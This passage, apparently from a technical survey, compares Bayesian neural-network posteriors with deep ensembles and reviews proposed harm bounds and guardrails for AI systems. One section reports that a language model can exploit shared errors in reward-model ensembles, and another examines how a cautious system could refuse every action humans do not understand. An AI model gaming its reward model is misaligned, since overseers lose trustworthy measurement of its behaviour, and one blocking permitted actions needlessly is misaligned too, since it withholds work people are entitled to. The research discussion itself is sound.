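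They also allowed the members' weights to differ and chose the weights that gave the best predictions on held-out images. These weights were almost exactly equal. This supports treating the members as interchangeable for ordinary prediction, but the weights measure how much each member helps predict images like those in the training set, not its posterior probability.

The Bayesian ensembles' only remaining advantage was slightly better detection of unfamiliar inputs, and in large ensembles this came with worse predictions on familiar ones. These methods approximate the posterior crudely, so the experiment does not show that the true posterior would do worse. The more careful samplers that Sommer and colleagues started from trained networks did improve on plain ensembles. The safest conclusion is that, for ordinary test data, finding several separate solutions provides most of the benefit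 of averaging, and approximating the posterior poorly around each solution can cancel the rest.

### Errors that every member shares

Averaging can only remove errors on which the members differ. Hülskamp and colleagues use an exact identity for the logarithmic loss:

average loss of the members = loss of the averaged prediction + gain from averaging

The gain is zero when all members agree and positive otherwise. Suppose one member gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their average loss is 1.20, the loss of the averaged prediction is 0.69, and the gain is 0.51. If both give it 0.1, the loss is 2.30 and the gain is zero. Someone who looked only at disagreement would see a warning in the first case but not in the second, where the loss is much higher.

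The transformers for tables that Hülskamp and colleagues trained show that the part of the error visible as disagreement between models can be hard to remove. As the number of synthetic training datasets grew, disagreement between independently trained models fell quickly at first and then leveled off, dropping only from 9.1% to 7.6% of predictions over the last stretch. Increasing the models from 1.5 million to 9 million weights reduced it from 7.5% to 5.9%. Ensembles of eight full-size models, with 27.5 million weights each, beat their average member on all 51 datasets in one benchmark. Each member was pretrained in its own run on separate data. Preparing the input differently for each member made no difference, so Hülskamp and colleagues attribute the gain to the independently pretrained weights.

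### Copies of one pretrained model

Developers of large language models can rarely afford several pretraining runs. A cheaper way to build an ensemble is to pretrain once and fine-tune several copies on the task's data, each with a different random seed.

In the two-weight example, suppose that pretraining ends at the weights (0.3, −0.8) and that developers fine-tune copies on the single example with input (1, 0) and output 1. Every copy ends at (1, −0.8) and predicts 0.2 on the input (1, 1), so the copies' predictions have zero variance, while the posterior under the standard Gaussian prior gives that prediction a variance of 1. Real copies differ somewhat, because they see the data in a different order and often begin with a new random output layer. But they all start from the same pretrained features, and if those features represent the background much better than the bird, all of the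 copies are likely to use the background.

Experiments on reward models support this. A reward model is a network that learns from people's judgements to score a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to earn high scores. The language model may find answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Both did better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles generalised better. The language model could still exploit errors in even these ensembles, because all the members made similar mistakes on some kinds of answer.

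So separate pretraining helps, but members that share an architecture and a dataset can still share a flaw. Separate pretraining is also more practical for small models than it may seem. Hülskamp and colleagues trained eight full-size models for 27.5% of the usual number of steps each, or about 2.2 times the usual number in total, and the ensemble roughly matched the official model on classification. Because the members could train in parallel, training took about 0.37 times as long.

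For the largest models, an ensemble of fine-tuned copies is therefore a poor approximation to samples from the posterior under the network prior. This is a weakness in premise 2, but it doesn't automatically favour the Bayesian side. A posterior over the fine-tuned weights alone, with the pretrained features held fixed, would also miss the uncertainty about those features. Capturing it would require Bayesian inference over the pretraining as well, which nobody can yet do accurately for models of this size.

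## How the posterior behaves on inputs unlike the training data

Bayesian neural networks sampled with HMC can do worse on unfamiliar inputs than a single trained network. Bayesian networks nevertheless have a reputation for handling such inputs well. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), for example, lists improved robustness out of distribution among their advantages over ordinary networks. This reputation comes mostly from approximations that take less compute than HMC but should be much further from the true posterior.

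### Worse than one network

In their HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues also tested the samples on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of intensity. HMC was the least robust of the methods they compared, and at high intensities even a single network trained with SGD did better. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) set out to explain this in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In their most striking example, the HMC average correctly classified 44% of the most heavily pixelated images, which a person can still easily recognise, while the MAP solution correctly classified 69%. On clean images, the HMC average was more than five percentage points better than the MAP solution.

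They repeated the comparison with smaller networks and added deep ensembles of ten members. With convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), the ensembles consistently beat HMC on corrupted digits. When fog or brightness was added, HMC with one of the two weight priors did no better than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, HMC with the same networks was almost 20 percentage points less accurate than both the ensemble and the MAP solution. With fully connected networks, however, all the methods did about equally well on the house numbers. HMC was also competitive when the digits were only shifted, rotated or rescaled.

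Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but made other results worse, with little improvement on average.

The HMC average's lower accuracy might be acceptable if its confidence fell accordingly. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its probabilities were better on average than the MAP solution's, but under heavy corruption they were much worse than the ensemble's. On the most heavily pixelated images, they were also worse than the MAP solution's.

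### Dead pixels

The explanation starts with the corners of the MNIST images, which are always black. Izmailov and colleagues call a pixel that is black in every training image a dead pixel. A unit in the first layer of a fully connected network computes

φ(x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + b)

where φ is the activation function, each x is the brightness of a pixel and b is a constant that the network learns. If pixel i is dead, xᵢ is zero in all the training images, so xᵢwᵢ is zero whatever the weight wᵢ is. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on wᵢ. If the weight prior treats wᵢ as independent of all the other weights, W′, Bayes' rule gives

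p(wᵢ, W′ | D) = [p(D | W′) p(W′) / p(D)] × p(wᵢ) = p(W′ | D) p(wᵢ)

The dead-pixel lemma states that if pixel i is zero in every training image, and the prior on its first-layer weight wᵢ is independent of the other weights, then the posterior for wᵢ is the same as its prior. Each posterior sample therefore has a random value for wᵢ, whereas the MAP solution has the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for the usual Gaussian prior. Weight decay in ordinary training also drives wᵢ to zero.

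Suppose a corrupted image has 100 dead pixels with a brightness of 1 instead of 0. Each posterior sample then adds the sum of 100 random weights to the unit's input. If the prior variance of each weight is 1/100, a value used in these experiments, this sum has a standard deviation of 1, whereas the MAP solution adds nothing.

Averaging many samples would cancel this noise in a linear model. In the earlier two-weight example, the unconstrained weight made predictions on the new input more variable but left their mean unchanged. But a network is not linear. A ReLU unit whose input should be 0 normally outputs 0, but if its input is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it outputs about 0.40 on average, because only the negative values become zero. The next layer receives this error, and averaging doesn't remove it. Izmailov and colleagues also proved that, under some technical conditions,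 a bright enough dead pixel determines which class a sampled network predicts, whatever the rest of the image shows.

The lemma applies to the exact posterior, so it holds whether or not the HMC chains ran for long enough. Taking more samples made little difference. On brightened digits, the average was 22% accurate with 100 samples and 23% with 1,200.

Dead pixels are only the simplest case. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness in training. Their contribution to a unit is

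w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)

The last term is always zero in training because x₁ − x₂ is zero. The data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference, which stays random in the posterior. Weight decay makes the two weights equal in the MAP solution. If noise later makes the pixels differ, the difference affects the predictions of the posterior samples but not those of the MAP solution.

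The general result covers any linear dependence, meaning any weighted sum of the inputs that is constant across the training data. The proof rotates the coordinates so that this sum becomes a single dead input. Rotation doesn't change a Gaussian prior with equal variances, so the lemma still applies. In a convolutional network, the relevant dependences are those within the small image patches that the first layer processes. Shifting an image barely changes its patches, but adding noise breaks the patterns in them, which fits the results on corrupted digits.

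Two further experiments support this account. The MAP solution was very robust to noise added only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, but HMC was not. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the images vary most. Small training sets should also hurt HMC's accuracy, since a few images leave many directions unconstrained. With 50 training images, HMC classified 53.4% of ordinary test digits correctly and the MAP solution 66.4%, but with 1,000 images both scored about 90%.

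### Why cruder methods escape

Variational inference usually gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. On MNIST, this crude approximation was often more robust than HMC:

| Test images | MAP solution | Variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Increased brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
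| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The two neighbouring pixels show why. In the posterior, w₁ + w₂ is nearly fixed and w₁ − w₂ is free, so if one weight goes up, the other must go down. Independent Gaussians can't represent this dependence. They can keep the sum nearly fixed only by keeping both weights nearly fixed, which also removes most of the random variation in w₁ − w₂. A Gaussian that allowed correlations between weights would describe the posterior better and would bring the problem back.

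Other popular approximations, such as deep ensembles, avoid this problem because they stay close to MAP solutions. SWAG also avoids it because it uses weights from late in training, when weight decay has already shrunk the weights along directions the training data doesn't constrain.

SGD lacks this protection without weight decay. The weights on dead pixels keep their initial values, which do little harm only because they are normally small. When Izmailov and colleagues used larger initial weights and no weight decay, the networks became less robust to most corruptions.

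These results count against the sceptic's first two premises. Out of distribution, the HMC average generalises very differently from the MAP solution, even though they share the same prior and data, and it also generalises very differently from ensembles. But the results don't strengthen the case for Bayesian inference, because ordinary training did better.

Weight decay won't always do better than posterior sampling. Suppose a robot has a smoke detector that never went off during training. Weight decay would set the weight on its signal to zero, so the robot would stay just as confident when the detector did go off. Posterior samples would react to the signal in different ways, and their disagreement could serve as a warning. The robot should ignore a new signal from a dead pixel but not one from a smoke detector, and that distinction has to come from a prior because the training data look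 the same in both cases.

### Priors adapted to the inputs

Izmailov and colleagues therefore designed a prior that favours networks which ignore unfamiliar directions. They call it EmpCov, because it uses the empirical covariance of the training inputs, Σ. The weights of each first-layer unit have the prior

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

where α sets the overall scale, ε is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. In a direction where the training inputs have variance s², the prior variance of the weights is αs² + ε. A dead pixel's weight therefore has a variance of only ε. In the example with 100 dead pixels, setting ε to 0.0001 would reduce the standard deviation of the added noise from 1 to 0.1. The prior depends on the training inputs but not on their labels.

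The EmpCov prior improved the HMC results for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, making them competitive with deep ensembles. The accuracy of a convolutional network on MNIST under Gaussian noise rose from 32.7% to 58.3%. Changing the prior made almost no difference to accuracy on ordinary film reviews, but the prior matters much more when the data leave a direction unconstrained.

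The same convolutional network gained little in fog or increased brightness, for a different reason. These corruptions raise the average brightness of the image. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes the output of a convolutional filter (a small grid of weights) everywhere by c times the sum of its weights. If that change is large and negative, the ReLU activation outputs zero across the whole image and the information is lost. The researchers' second prior favors filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. With this prior, HMC roughly matched or beat the MAP solution on all but two of the benchmark's corruptions, but it gained nothing under Gaussian noise.

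Each repair thus addresses a kind of shift the researchers had already diagnosed. With the EmpCov prior, HMC still did worse than the MAP solution on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images, and the prior did not help with spurious features that predict the label perfectly. EmpCov also assumes that directions in which the inputs vary more matter more. In photographs of handwritten digits against many different wallpapers, the wallpaper might vary more than the digits, and the prior would then favour networks that rely on the wallpaper.

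*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead proposes a Bayesian method whose predictions become more uncertain when an input that hardly varied in training takes a new value, as one would want for the smoke detector. In experiments on real and synthetic data, the method was more accurate and better calibrated under covariate shift than existing methods.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

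A network can be robust to a shift in its inputs, still answering correctly, without detecting the shift. It can also detect that an input is unfamiliar without being able to answer correctly. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) examined detection in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* and argued that Bayesian inference does not automatically provide it.

The functions favoured by the posterior disagree far from the data only if the prior gives weight to many functions that agree near the data and differ far away. The usual argument that these functions agree on familiar inputs and disagree elsewhere therefore depends on the prior. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, g and h, which give different outputs for every input. A little data from one region is enough to rule out h, and the posterior then has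 no uncertainty left anywhere, including in regions with no data.

Some priors do this. A common choice for a Gaussian process is the RBF kernel, in which the prior covariance between the outputs at x and x′ depends only on the distance between them:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The constant ℓ sets how quickly the outputs become unrelated as their inputs move apart. After one noiseless observation at x₁, the posterior variance at x is 1 − k(x, x₁)². With ℓ = 1, this variance is 0 at x₁, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1, and over 0.999 at 3. The variance is low only near data, so it can measure how unfamiliar an input is.

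Standard networks have a different function prior. In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants added to each unit's input), multiplying the input by 100 also multiplies the output by 100. If the data fix the output at x₁, they also fix it at 100x₁, so the posterior has no uncertainty there, however far that is from the training data. Bias terms weaken this link, but D'Angelo and Henning found that the uncertainty of infinitely wide ReLU networks still did not track the distribution of the data. They used exact inference, so a poor approximation can't be the cause. HMC on small networks of moderate width gave similar patterns.

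The posterior of an infinitely wide ReLU network trained to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits was much less certain about some ordinary test digits than about some pictures of clothing. In a simple regression problem, two Gaussian weight priors of different widths both led to a good fit but to very different uncertainty away from the data.

This helps to explain why HMC was only slightly better than a deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, and worse than a specialised method. Sampling the posterior more accurately can't add uncertainty that the function prior doesn't imply.

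Recognising unfamiliar inputs can also conflict with generalising to them. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a repeating wave with the RBF kernel and with a kernel that assumes a repeating pattern. The repeating kernel had about half the squared error on held-out data (0.014 instead of 0.029) and correctly continued the wave far beyond the data. But it was also confident there, so its uncertainty could not be used to detect that the inputs were new. A developer who knows that the pattern repeats would want this confidence, but if the assumption were false, the model would make wrong predictions with the same confidence.

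### Priors over functions

One way to get a more suitable function prior is to change the architecture. D'Angelo and Henning showed that an infinitely wide network with a cosine activation has a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and that its uncertainty on a simple two-dimensional problem was similar to the RBF kernel's. Another way is to choose a Gaussian process with the desired behaviour and look for a weight prior that approximates it over a chosen set of inputs. In D'Angelo and Henning's example, the two priors matched only within the chosen range. A developer would therefore have to anticipate the unfamiliar inputs, or at least the region they come from, and the space of possible images or text is very large.

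Distance between pixel values is also a poor guide to similarity between images, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change nearly every value without changing what the photograph shows. Distance-aware methods therefore often measure distance between the features that a network computes. Fortuin describes *deep kernels*, which apply a kernel such as the RBF to these features. It seems impossible to choose the features before seeing any data, so developers usually learn them from data. This brings back part of the original problem, because if the learned features represent the background of a photograph but not the animal, an unfamiliar animal against a familiar background will look close to the training data.

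Even when distance between inputs is meaningful, an RBF kernel doesn't guarantee the best uncertainty estimates. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala et al., 2025) compared a Gaussian process that used this kernel with several kinds of small network at predicting three coefficients in a turbulent flow model from only two inputs. Within the training range, the Gaussian process had less than a twentieth of the deep ensemble's error. Outside it, the two were about equally accurate, but the ensemble gave higher probability to the correct values in both regions tested. The computation needed for an exact Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of training examples.

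### Tests on real shifts

In practice, shifts come more often from new places, people or equipment than from artificial noise. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared many approximate Bayesian methods on six datasets from WILDS, a collection built around such shifts. The tasks included identifying animals in photographs from new camera locations and predicting the ratings new reviewers gave products.

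For the convolutional networks, ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than methods that explore around a single solution, even when all the ensemble members started from the same pretrained network and initially differed only in their last layers. Replacing each member with an approximate posterior around it improved the results only slightly.

The pattern was different for the two text tasks, in which the researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer. Ensembles brought no benefit, and variational inference was the most accurate method. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members all ended up around the same solution because they started close together. That can't be the whole explanation, since their convolutional ensembles also shared a pretrained starting point and did benefit. They acknowledge that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT.

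They also measured how close each method came to the HMC predictions on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Several approximations around a single solution, including SWAG, came closer than deep ensembles did. This is a doubtful advantage, because HMC itself was less robust than the ensembles on these images. They did not run HMC on the WILDS tasks, so their results don't show how the exact posterior would handle those shifts. They also did not test methods with function-space priors. They tested one distance-aware method, SNGP, which replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process, but they caution that its results are not directly comparable with the others.

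More recently, in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise sleep stages in recordings from ordinary mice. They then tested the networks on five other groups, including mice with narcolepsy, mice from other laboratories, and rats. The table shows results for one of their two network designs and for two established sleep-scoring methods. F1 measures accuracy, giving each sleep stage equal weight. The detection score, like the one in the HMC study, measures how well uncertainty separates the new groups from ordinary mice, with 0.5 as chance.

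| Method | F1, ordinary mice | F1, new groups | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 89.7 | 76.0 | 0.72 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | 0.81 |
| Ensemble with SWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | 0.83 |
| Spindle | 89.2 | 79.6 | 0.88 |
| Somnotate | 90.4 | 72.1 | 0.86 |

Averaging helped much more on the new groups than on ordinary mice, and the plain ensemble provided most of the gain. With the other network design, the gain on the new groups was smaller, from 77.1 to 79.7, and adding SWAG to the ensemble lowered the score to 78.9. The plain ensemble consists of networks trained in the usual way, and the SWAG ensemble consists of distributions fitted around such networks, so these results are also not evidence that the exact posterior would do well.

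The two established methods detected the new groups best, although neither averages over a posterior. Somnotate, which doesn't use a neural network, had the lowest F1 score on those groups but was nearly the best at flagging them as unfamiliar.

Sørensen and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could show where two human experts had labelled a recording differently. Averaging did not consistently improve the results. They suggest that such disagreements may come from ambiguity in the recordings or in the way people label them.

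## Rare hypotheses and small probabilities of harm

The tests so far mostly measured the accuracy and calibration of the averaged predictions. But a hypothesis that predicts a catastrophe could have such a small posterior probability that it barely affects the average. The sceptic's third premise is that hypotheses too rare to appear in an ensemble could not usefully guide action anyway.

### What N draws can rule out

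Suppose a developer has N independent draws from the posterior, and all of them predict that an action is harmless. Let m be the total posterior probability of the networks that predict harm. Each draw misses these networks with probability 1 − m, so all N draws miss them with probability (1 − m)^N. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − m)^N = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

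The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, about 2.996. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the same approximation to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can conclude only that the risk of death is probably below 3%.

The sceptic cited Hoeffding's inequality for a limit near 1/N. It states that the average of N independent numbers between 0 and 1 falls at least ε below its expected value with probability at most exp(−2Nε²). Here the observed average is 0 and the expected value is m, so ε = m. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives m ≈ 1.22/√N, which shrinks much more slowly than 3/N:

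| Draws, all predicting no harm | Exact 95% bound | Bound from Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 100 | 3% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4% |

Hoeffding's inequality alone doesn't support the sceptic's figure, but the figure is about right. Kakade's *Hoeffding, Chernoff, Bennet, and Bernstein Bounds* gives a sharper inequality that reduces to (1 − m)^N when no draw predicts harm. It also covers networks that output probabilities instead of a yes or no. If 100 draws give an average harm probability of 0.1%, the 95% upper bound on the Bayesian model average is about 3.4%.

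These limits are weak for catastrophic risks. Five draws could all miss networks with 45% of the posterior probability. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 draws, the same number that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives for harm-free test prompts. Getting it below one in a million takes about three million draws. The calculation assumes that the members are independent posterior draws, so an ensemble whose members share mistakes can rule out even less.

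Bengio proposed looking for rare hypotheses by sampling from P(H | harm, a, c, D), the posterior restricted to cases in which the action causes harm. If the hypotheses that predict harm have a total weight of one in a million, ordinary sampling would need about a million draws to find one, but nearly every draw from the restricted distribution would produce one. The developer would still have to estimate these hypotheses' total weight to judge whether they are plausible enough to matter.

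A developer could try something similar with ordinary training by requiring a network to fit the data while also predicting harm from the proposed action. If it fits the data almost as well as a network trained without this requirement, the possible harm deserves attention. This test is cruder than a posterior because it compares only the best fits and ignores the volume of parameter space around them. But it avoids the 3/N limit, which applies to random sampling and not to every method without a posterior.

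### The paralysis objection

Second, the sceptic argues that hypotheses like "there is harm whenever a human would be confused" would stop a cautious system from ever acting. If people label only the cases they understand, this hypothesis fits the training data as well as the correct one. If it is also ten bits longer, then under Bengio's prior it keeps about a thousandth of the correct hypothesis's weight, however much data of this kind the system is trained on. If the correct hypothesis has most of the posterior probability, a system that tolerates only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of harm would reject every action that people don't understand, and those are the actions for which they most need its judgement.

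Averaging doesn't solve this problem, because the overcautious hypothesis alone adds about 0.1% to the average probability of harm. Later evidence might help. If some confusing actions turn out to be plainly harmless, they count against the hypothesis, but they wouldn't count against a version that predicts only harms nobody would notice.

Skalse replied in the LessWrong dispute that many individually unlikely models can still make the same predictions about what matters. Any particular floor plan may have a probability below one in a million for a randomly chosen building, but the building almost certainly has a door. Similarly, a system might be unsure of every complete model of the world and still be confident that an action is safe.

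This answers the worry that a system with a million hypotheses could never be confident of anything. It does not fully answer the paralysis objection, because a few hypotheses predict harm from every action. A system that required an action to be safe under every hypothesis would never act, but one that ignored hypotheses with a combined probability below 0.1% might. The reply therefore works only if the combined probability of the overcautious hypotheses is less than the developer is willing to ignore. Neither side estimated that probability, which depends on the prior.

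Measuring the risk of harm relative to abstaining can remove some false alarms. In the 2026 version of Bengio's proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the system withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with abstaining. A hypothesis that predicts the same harm either way would then no longer block every prediction, but one that predicts harm only when the system gives a prediction still could.

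### A bound from cautious theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025), Bengio and six co-authors worked out what a system can guarantee by heeding its more cautious hypotheses. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but no one knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the highest probability of harm that any member gives is never below the correct one. They extend this idea mathematically to theories that are not equally plausible.

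The first result assumes that the observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution. For an action in context x, the system picks the theory τ with the highest value of

P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D)

With enough data, the theory the system picks has a probability of harm at least as high as the true theory's. The true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability. If the system picks another theory, that theory has a lower posterior probability but at least as high a product of posterior probability and probability of harm, so its probability of harm must be higher.

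For example, suppose the true theory has a posterior probability of 60% and predicts a 10% chance of harm, while a rival has a posterior of 30% and predicts a 50% chance. Multiplying each posterior by the predicted chance of harm gives 0.06 and 0.15, so the system picks the rival and overestimates the risk. The result can fail early on, however. If the true theory has a posterior of only 10% and predicts a 90% chance of harm, while a rival has a posterior of 80% and predicts a 20% chance, the system picks the rival and badly underestimates the risk.

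The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed. Bengio and colleagues note that each observation raises the log odds of the true theory over a rival by, on average, the relative entropy between their predictions. If the predictions are so similar that the relative entropy is only 0.001 nats, it takes about 4,600 observations to reduce the rival's odds by a factor of 100. If the rival predicts exactly the same observations and differs only about harm, its odds never fall, and the theorem excludes this case.

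An AI system's actions also change what it observes later, so its data are rarely independent samples. The second result drops this assumption and relies on the fact that the true theory is unlikely ever to lose most of its initial weight. Suppose the true theory gives the next observation z a probability p*(z), and the weighted average of all the theories gives it p(z). Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's posterior by p*(z)/p(z), so it multiplies the reciprocal of that posterior by p(z)/p*(z). If the true theory is generating the data, the average of this factor is

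Σ p*(z) × p(z)/p*(z) = Σ p(z) ≤ 1

The reciprocal therefore never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, such a quantity has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If its prior is 1% and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.05%.

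The system can therefore ignore theories with very little weight. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the total probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. This example, with made-up numbers, shows how the choice of α matters:

| Theory | Posterior | Share of mass ranked at or above it | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
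| A | 60% | 100% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 2% |
| C | 8% | 8.2% | 5% |
| D | 1.5% | 1.5% | 40% |
| E | 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% |

The average probability of harm is 2.7%. With α = 0.05, the system keeps A, B and C, and its estimate is 5%, the highest of their predictions. With α = 0.01, it also keeps D, and the estimate rises to 40%. With α = 0.001, it also keeps E, which might be the hypothesis about confused humans, and the estimate rises to 100%.

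By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the system's estimate in any context. The 1 − δ probability applies to the whole future at once, so the result is much stronger than a separate guarantee for each decision.

### The price of the guarantee

The condition can require an extremely small α. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰, and α must be smaller still. A set that inclusive will almost certainly contain overcautious theories, so relying on the guarantee risks the paralysis that the sceptic predicted.

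A developer can make this condition easier to meet by collecting data before relying on the guarantee and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. Suppose the true theory then has a weight of 50%, and an overcautious rival has a thousandth of that, or 0.05%, though it fits the data equally well. With δ = 5%, any α below 0.025 satisfies the theorem, so α = 0.02 would exclude the rival. With δ = 0.01%, α would have to be below 0.00005, so the rival would stay in. In general, a developer can exclude a theory with a thousandth of the true theory's weight only by accepting a δ above about one in a thousand. This restriction is reasonable, since the data give no other grounds for dismissing the theory.

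Both results also require the true theory to have a positive prior probability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that the guarantee has no approximate version that holds if this condition fails. It also argues that checking the condition would mean checking that the system can model the world well enough to foresee harm, which is much of the original safety problem.

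The first point is slightly too strong. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior can concentrate on the theories closest to it. But the theory that best predicts ordinary observations may still be wrong about a rare disaster. Bengio and colleagues also show that the posterior may never settle. If a coin is fair but the only two theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time, the odds between them will keep swinging back and forth by ever larger amounts.

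Another objection in the critique is that the proofs cover only a countable set of theories. This is a minor problem for networks, because a computer stores each weight with limited precision, so the weights have only finitely many possible settings. The number of settings is a bigger problem. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 of them, so the prior probability of a typical setting is too small for the theorem to be useful. Developers would have to treat all the settings that compute the same function as one theory. Even then, each complete theory of the world could have a tiny prior. Bengio and colleagues list bounds for partial theories as an open problem.

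### Acting only on agreement

The second bound adapts an idea from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes a learner that imitates a demonstrator, such as a human expert, and can ask the demonstrator to take over at any step. The learner keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator's behavior and selects the leading models by the same rule with α. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

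Suppose there are two leading models. One gives a probability of 70% to turning left and 30% to turning right, and the other gives 50% to each. The lowest probability is 50% for left and 30% for right, so the learner turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 20%. If one model gave 100% to left and the other gave 100% to right, the learner would always ask for help. Bengio and colleagues reversed this rule by taking the highest probability of harm instead of the lowest probability of each action.

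Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model stays among the leading models with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also proved that the learner asks for help less and less often, and that events very unlikely with the demonstrator in control remain unlikely with the learner in control. Like the later harm bounds, these results require the true model to be among the candidates.

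The bound on requests for help is very loose. With two possible actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, it limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 5 × 10¹⁵ over the learner's lifetime. The learner needed far less help in a small simulation, where it recommended restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, choosing among about half a million models of the demonstrator, with α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the learner asked for help an average of 487 times per run. A client needed a recommendation at only three-eighths of the steps, so the learner asked at about 4% of those steps.

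This learner can escape paralysis by learning from the demonstrator, which a system that can only block actions can't do. When the models disagree, the demonstrator's choice is evidence about which of them is right, so needless caution tends to decline. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a similar mentor might keep their system from becoming too cautious. But a mentor who doesn't understand an action can't show whether it is safe, so adding one does not resolve the sceptic's example.

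### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a bandit problem, a simulated slot machine with ten arms. In each episode, every arm has ten random binary features, and a hidden list of ten binary numbers determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features it has, and random noise changes each actual reward. The agent is given the features but not the hidden list. It starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible lists, updates them after every reward, and tends to choose the arms with the highest expected reward.

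If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and kills the agent, which ends the episode. High rewards are therefore both desirable and dangerous. Before each step, a guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a chosen limit. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail blocks all the arms.

Over 10,000 episodes, the results depended strongly on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail considered few theories and rarely blocked anything, so the agent often died. More risk brought more reward up to a point, but with a limit of 10% and a high α, early deaths began to reduce the reward. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. The guardrail based on the bound for independent data was about as cautious, although the agent's changing choices violated the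 bound's assumptions.

At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like one that used the average probability of harm, sometimes with less reward and more deaths and sometimes the reverse. With a limit of 10%, even a guardrail given the hidden list allowed many deaths, because an agent that took 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of death, would die 93% of the time.

In a separate test with random actions, the guardrail overestimated harm much more often than the theorem requires when α was large. But for actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, it usually underestimated the danger at large α. The high overall rate of overestimates came from safer actions, which matter less. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005.

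The experiment tested the method under nearly ideal conditions, with an exact posterior and a small set of theories that always included the true one. Even so, the cautious rule had no clear advantage over the average, which an ensemble of posterior draws could estimate. This result gives the sceptic some support, but the experiment did not include the case where the rule should help most, when only one rare theory predicts a disaster.

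### Whether the bounds need a full posterior

The second bound uses the posterior only to decide which theories to keep. The system then takes the highest risk that any of them predicts, regardless of their weights. The selection rule compares each theory's weight with the total weight of the theories ranked at or above it. The denominator p(D) in Bayes' rule cancels in this comparison, so the rule needs only the prior times the likelihood.

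A good set of candidate theories could therefore replace the full posterior. If the set were certain to include the true theory, the highest risk predicted by any theory in it would be a valid upper bound on the true risk, even if the theories' probabilities were unknown. The posterior would only help to shorten the list and reduce false alarms. The bound would still hold without the true theory if the set included another theory that predicted at least as much harm from the same action.

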